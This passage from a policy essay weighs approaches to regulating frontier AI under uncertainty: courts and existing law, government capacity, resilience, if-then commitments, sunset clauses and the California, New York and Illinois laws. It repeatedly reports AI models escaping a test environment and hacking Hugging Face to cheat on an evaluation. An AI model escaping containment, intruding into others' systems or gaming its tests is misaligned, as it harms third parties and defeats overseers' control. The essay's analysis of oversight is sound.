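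METR's work suggests that this chance need not be small, at least for some questions. In eleven weeks, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff produced an answer that surprised several people who follow the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% in 2026. A government that could require every leading developer to grant the same access could learn a great deal within a year.

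However, it would be learning about AI, and only indirectly about AI policy. In the example, finding out whether AI was dangerous also settled whether the rule would help. A real government could find out whether AI is dangerous and, like Marsh, still be unsure whether a rule would help.

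## Policies designed to be revised

A government that is unsure whether a rule would help can look for measures that do little damage if they are mistaken. People who accept most of the argument for caution disagree about which measures qualify. Some would rely on the law that courts already apply. Others would spend heavily on preparing the government to act later, or on making society better able to withstand any harm AI causes.

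### Existing law and the courts

Dickinson would mostly govern AI with existing rules. A company that carelessly injures someone must pay compensation, and a seller who lies about a product commits fraud, whatever technology they used. Judges apply these rules once they know what happened and who suffered, so nobody has to predict how AI will develop.

He thinks legislators are bad at predicting technology. In his account, people greet an invention with wonder, then fear it, then restrict it. The Catholic Church first welcomed the printing press as a "divine art" and later saw it as a threat to Church authority. Comic books, radio and video games went through a similar cycle. He also expects large companies to shape technology laws to suit themselves.

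Two lawsuits in California are testing how far older laws apply to AI. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that they were looking for information that would let them cheat on an internal evaluation. In September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under the state's computer-access law. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the group wants a court to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems and is not asking for money. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

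California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General, 2026), his office accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Bonta also calls OpenAI a "public nuisance" (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). Public nuisance is a centuries-old legal doctrine about conduct that harms a whole community.

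Computer-access and nuisance claims don't require a law about AI, which supports Dickinson's argument. But courts can be slow. Local governments in California began suing former makers of lead paint in 2000, and their public nuisance case ended in 2019 with a settlement of $305 million. Lawsuits are also a weak deterrent against an accident that would cost more than the developer is worth.

*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) objects that stopgaps make later regulation harder. The idea comes from programmers, who speak of "technical debt" when a shortcut gets software out on time but makes every later change take more work. A government builds up regulatory debt when it relies on laws written for other purposes and industries instead of passing suitable ones.

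In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman consider this kind of "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute.

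The charge only partly fits Dickinson's proposal. A judge who applies negligence law to a chatbot is using a general rule for its ordinary purpose, whereas officials who use an export law to stop a product launch are improvising. But when courts can't offer a quick remedy, officials will use whatever powers they have, so a policy of passing no new laws could lead to more improvising.

Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency to enforce rules on safety testing, competition and data. They doubt that the industry could regulate itself through a body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers, because that body works under a government agency and nearly a century of securities law. The agency they propose might clear the backlog of overdue regulation, but it would have to be right about far more than frontier models, and it would be hard to abolish if it went wrong.

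### Preparing the government to act

Winter and Bullock want governments to prepare for heavy rules without adopting them yet. They assume that AI may transform society within ten years, that nobody knows how best to govern it, that it will need some oversight, and that oversight institutions take years to build.

Winter and Bullock separate transparency duties, which require companies to publish information, from reporting duties, which require them to send it to the government in confidence. Outside researchers can examine what a company publishes, while a confidential report can include details that would help a thief or a competitor. Winter and Bullock would also protect employees who report a serious danger even if nobody has broken a law, as federal law already does for railway workers. They would expand government testing of models, noting that Britain's testing institute gets roughly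 ten times as much funding as the American one. Under their proposal, Congress would let an agency define "frontier model" and update the definition when a compute threshold went out of date.

They claim that all this would impose "only negligible burdens" on AI companies. That is plausible for reporting. A company that employed 20 people at $400,000 each to prepare its reports would spend $8 million a year. That is 1.6% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the size at which California's heaviest duties begin, and 0.016% for one with $50 billion.

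The claim is weaker for security, which Winter and Bullock also want the government to improve. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI said that safer training and testing had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. Darren Kimura, a chief executive quoted in the same article, said smaller competitors may be less able to absorb such costs. Winter and Bullock would keep security standards voluntary but might make them a condition of federal contracts, so a company that depended on those contracts would have little choice but to comply. They acknowledge that audits cost more than reports and that a badly designed reporting requirement could harm innovation.

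Critics might also worry that an agency with more staff, information and powers will use them even when there is no need. Winter and Bullock answer that elected officials can oversee the agency, and that a well-informed government will be less heavy-handed in an emergency. They leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals because a government could abuse them.

The events of June, two months after the essay came out, support both sides. Officials restricted Anthropic's models with a power they already had, so keeping the government weak would not have prevented the intervention. But they used an export law for a purpose far from its usual one, and a future administration might treat new powers the same way. Building capacity is therefore much safer than adopting a permanent licence, but whether it helps depends on who will be in office.

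### Resilience and limits on access

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more trust in defences spread across society. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which changed the economy only as fast as people could reorganise their work. They mainly recommend building resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. For example, a government might help hospitals find flaws in their software, or require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences.

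They reject policies based on estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, because no record of similar events and no precise model supports those estimates. They would instead choose policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. Better hospital security is one such policy, because it protects patients whether or not an attacker uses AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose most attempts to limit who can obtain powerful AI, including licences, export controls and bans on open weights. They consider such limits brittle because protection depends on a single barrier. Suppose a restriction keeps a dangerous model from 95% of attackers, while four independent defences that each stop half of all attacks together stop 1 − 0.5^4, or about 94%. If someone leaks the model's weights, the restriction stops nobody, whereas if one defence fails, the other three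 still stop 87.5% of attacks.

They add that limits on access would leave more products relying on the same few models, so a single flaw could affect them all. In the 2000s, computer worms spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. Researchers outside the licensed companies would also lose the deep access they need to study a model's safety.

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the same two writers list three features that make a government intervention "extraordinary": it restricts people before any harm has occurred, it puts the burden on companies not directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses normal lawmaking. An intervention with more of these features needs a stronger justification. A licensing law passed by Congress would have the first two, and an emergency order could have all three.

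The essay contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which require enriched uranium. AI has no bottleneck as hard to get around, and Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that freely available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. They see some value in a short delay if defenders use it to prepare. They also note that programs anyone can download for free have outperformed people at finding security flaws for years. Attackers could use these programs, but defenders adopted them as standard tools.

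One objection is that a defence that takes years to build won't stop an attack that comes within months. Kapoor and Narayanan concede much of this. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping websites before defences improved, and schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly protected. They also explain that governments have neglected resilience because it takes money and cooperation from many agencies, which the US federal government is bad at organising. An official who doubts that this will change soon has a reason to prefer a cruder restriction that one agency can enforce.

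In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) write that resilience was still "the most neglected component" of the defences against AI by November 2026. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and very capable models to remain widely available, which makes the neglect more serious.

Resilience also works better against some harms than others. The four defences in the example let through 6.25% of attacks. A bank can survive that rate of successful fraud, but one successful release of an engineered virus might cause a pandemic. If the restriction and the four defences worked independently, using both would let through about 0.3% of attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that the two are not independent, because restricting a model also keeps it from people who could use it to strengthen the defences.

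Losing control of an AI system is harder to fit into their approach. They call such a catastrophe speculative, and argue that a system that pursued its goals recklessly would fail at minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with important ones. The OpenAI models did fail early, before their release, but they broke into another company's systems during testing. Testing meant to reveal dangerous behaviour can therefore do harm itself.

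### If-then commitments

Legislators can also plan for change by writing an *if-then commitment*, a rule that takes effect only if a stated event occurs. For example, if a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, its developer may not release it until its safeguards have passed a test. Someone who thinks no model will ever be that capable can accept the rule because they expect it never to apply. The legislature also decides on its response in advance, without the pressure of an emergency.

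The rule is only as good as the test that triggers it. In the earlier example about Anthropic's draft bill, where releasing a dangerous model caused 100 units of harm and blocking a safe one caused 2, releasing every model caused 10 units on average and blocking every model caused 1.8. One model in ten was dangerous. Suppose a test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. Blocking only the models it flags causes

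0.1 × 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 2 = 1.09 units,

which is better than either. But if the test catches only half of the dangerous models, the harm rises to 5.09 units, and blocking everything would be safer. The if-then rule is the best of the three only if the test catches more than about 83% of them.

Developers have already tried a voluntary version in their safety frameworks, where they list dangerous capabilities and state what they will do if a model reaches them. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that a coming model, Astra, had reached the company's critical threshold for cyberattacks, and paused some internal work until it had better security. In that case, the commitment seems to have changed what the company did.

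In another case, people disagreed about what the commitment required. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its framework required for a model with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards applied only when high cybersecurity risk occurred together with another capability, but it called its wording "ambiguous", according to Fortune. A legislature writing such a rule would need to define what the rule requires as carefully as what triggers it.

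Companies can also weaken their commitments. In *Silent Revision* (2026), Louis Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute traced 710 commitments through successive versions of developers' safety frameworks. Of the changes he found, 75% weakened or removed a commitment. When companies described their revisions, they did not clearly identify 64% of the important changes, and they left out 30% altogether. They were less open about weakening a commitment (70% not clearly identified) than about strengthening one (52%).

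These figures are limited because an AI system did the first round of coding and no second person coded the documents independently. A company may also have good reasons to drop a promise that proved useless. Even so, flexibility is valuable to the public only if the company that benefits from a change doesn't also control it. Zhu recommends that companies list every change, because a general justification can leave readers unaware of what has changed.

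### Sunset clauses and scheduled review

A *sunset clause* makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Veto points normally protect existing laws, but they make an expiring law harder to keep. In the US Senate, for example, 41 members can usually block a repeal, and they can block a renewal in the same way. A sunset clause therefore makes a bad law less likely to survive, but it also makes a good law more likely to lapse.

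These clauses have a mixed record of leading to real revision. In 2001, Congress set an expiry date for sixteen surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act, and in 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. It kept renewing one of the other two, which the government was using to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, leaked the programme's existence in 2013. The leak changed the result when the expiry date next forced Congress to vote, in 2015, and Congress ended the bulk collection.

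State governments have more experience with sunset laws. Colorado passed the first general sunset law for state agencies in 1976, and 35 other states followed within a few years. By 1990, about a third of the 36 had repealed or suspended their laws, often because the reviews took a lot of work and closed few agencies. Texas kept its system. A permanent commission with its own staff reviews each agency, usually every twelve years, and these reviews have led the state to close or merge dozens of agencies. In 2019, however, Texas legislators failed to agree on a bill to renew the board that licenses plumbers, and the governor had to use his disaster powers to keep it open.

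These examples suggest that an expiry date works best when somebody is assigned to collect evidence beforehand. They don't show how the same laws would have fared without expiry dates, since legislatures may attach them mainly to laws they already doubt. An early expiry date can also discourage companies from preparing, as the expected delay to Europe's AI rules may have done.

A milder device, the *scheduled review*, requires someone to examine the law by a certain date. The law stays in force whatever they find, which avoids accidental lapses but also lets legislators ignore the findings. Under California's SB 53, for example, a state department must recommend every year from 2027 whether to update the law's main definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

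### The laws in California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 comes closest to what many advocates of caution want. Large frontier developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must follow it. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification for the change. They must also regularly send the state their assessment of catastrophic risks from their internal use of their own models. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

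New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 build on the same idea. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the duties under the New York law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls SB 315 the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

| Law | Applies from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
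| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Register with the state; publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

Legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts have introduced related bills, which CSIS sees as a sign of an emerging consensus. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

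Only California's law has been in force long enough to provide any evidence, and it failed its first major test. The state said the Hugging Face hack fell below the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The public learned of the hack because OpenAI chose to disclose it, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The law was meant to give the government information, but it did not require companies to report some of the most important incidents of its first year.

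Critics had already found other weaknesses. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that SB 53 set a very low floor, since a company can adopt any safety plan it likes as long as it is honest about the plan and follows it. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies for whistleblower protection. Winter and Bullock explain that the new protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing catastrophic risks. An engineer on another team who comes across a danger may have to rely on California's older law, which protects people who report rule violations.

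California has started to revise its approach. In August, OpenAI asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training, although it had lobbied against the original bill. In September, Governor Newsom issued an order that revived parts of SB 1047, which he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they call for the state to set baseline safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. They would also let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency and limit the use of AI to build more powerful AI.

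That last power would be a bold intervention, and California proposed it less than eleven months after its disclosure law, SB 53, took effect. Supporters can see this as the plan working, because the state started with a light rule and moved to a stronger one when the evidence changed. People who worry about giving the government such forceful powers can see it as what they feared. SB 53 deserves little of the credit or blame, because the governor was responding largely to evidence from incidents the law did not cover.

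### Whether light rules are neutral

Even light rules, which forbid little, can favor one view of the future over others by making some later policies harder to adopt. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report by thirteen writers led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, supports SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before making larger commitments. But it warns that California's early choices about the law will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. For example, if each developer writes its own safety standard, auditors will learn to check companies against those standards, and a stricter common standard may become harder to introduce.

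Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge the problem in their own proposals. They think most resilience policies would help whatever happens, but that some, including encouraging competition and publishing models' weights, might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They would pursue these policies cautiously for now and be ready to change course. That is possible with most of them, but weights can't be withdrawn once they are published.

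They also argue that a government should not limit people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a serious objection to a ban justified only by a disputed forecast. But if an AI company exposes the public to a risk because it believes the risk is small, reasonable people can reject that belief too. So a government cannot use this principle to decide which disputed forecast to act on while it waits for better evidence.

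Winter and Bullock also object to deregulation that would close off later choices. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a larger bill. Winter and Bullock opposed the moratorium because Congress passes few laws (27 in 2023) and would probably have neither reversed it nor replaced the state laws with federal ones. Even a temporary ban on regulation could therefore have fixed policy for the decade in which they think AI may transform society.

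A government that adopts only light rules still takes a side, as the earlier example of a disclosure rule and a law to slow the laboratories shows. Nearly everyone could support the disclosure rule, but adopting it alone means rejecting the law. That choice makes sense only if the government puts the probability that alignment is hard below about 43%, or expects to learn more while it can still act. Someone who puts the probability at 70% expects the rejected law to be worth 3.8 units, and would say the government has already chosen the more optimistic view.
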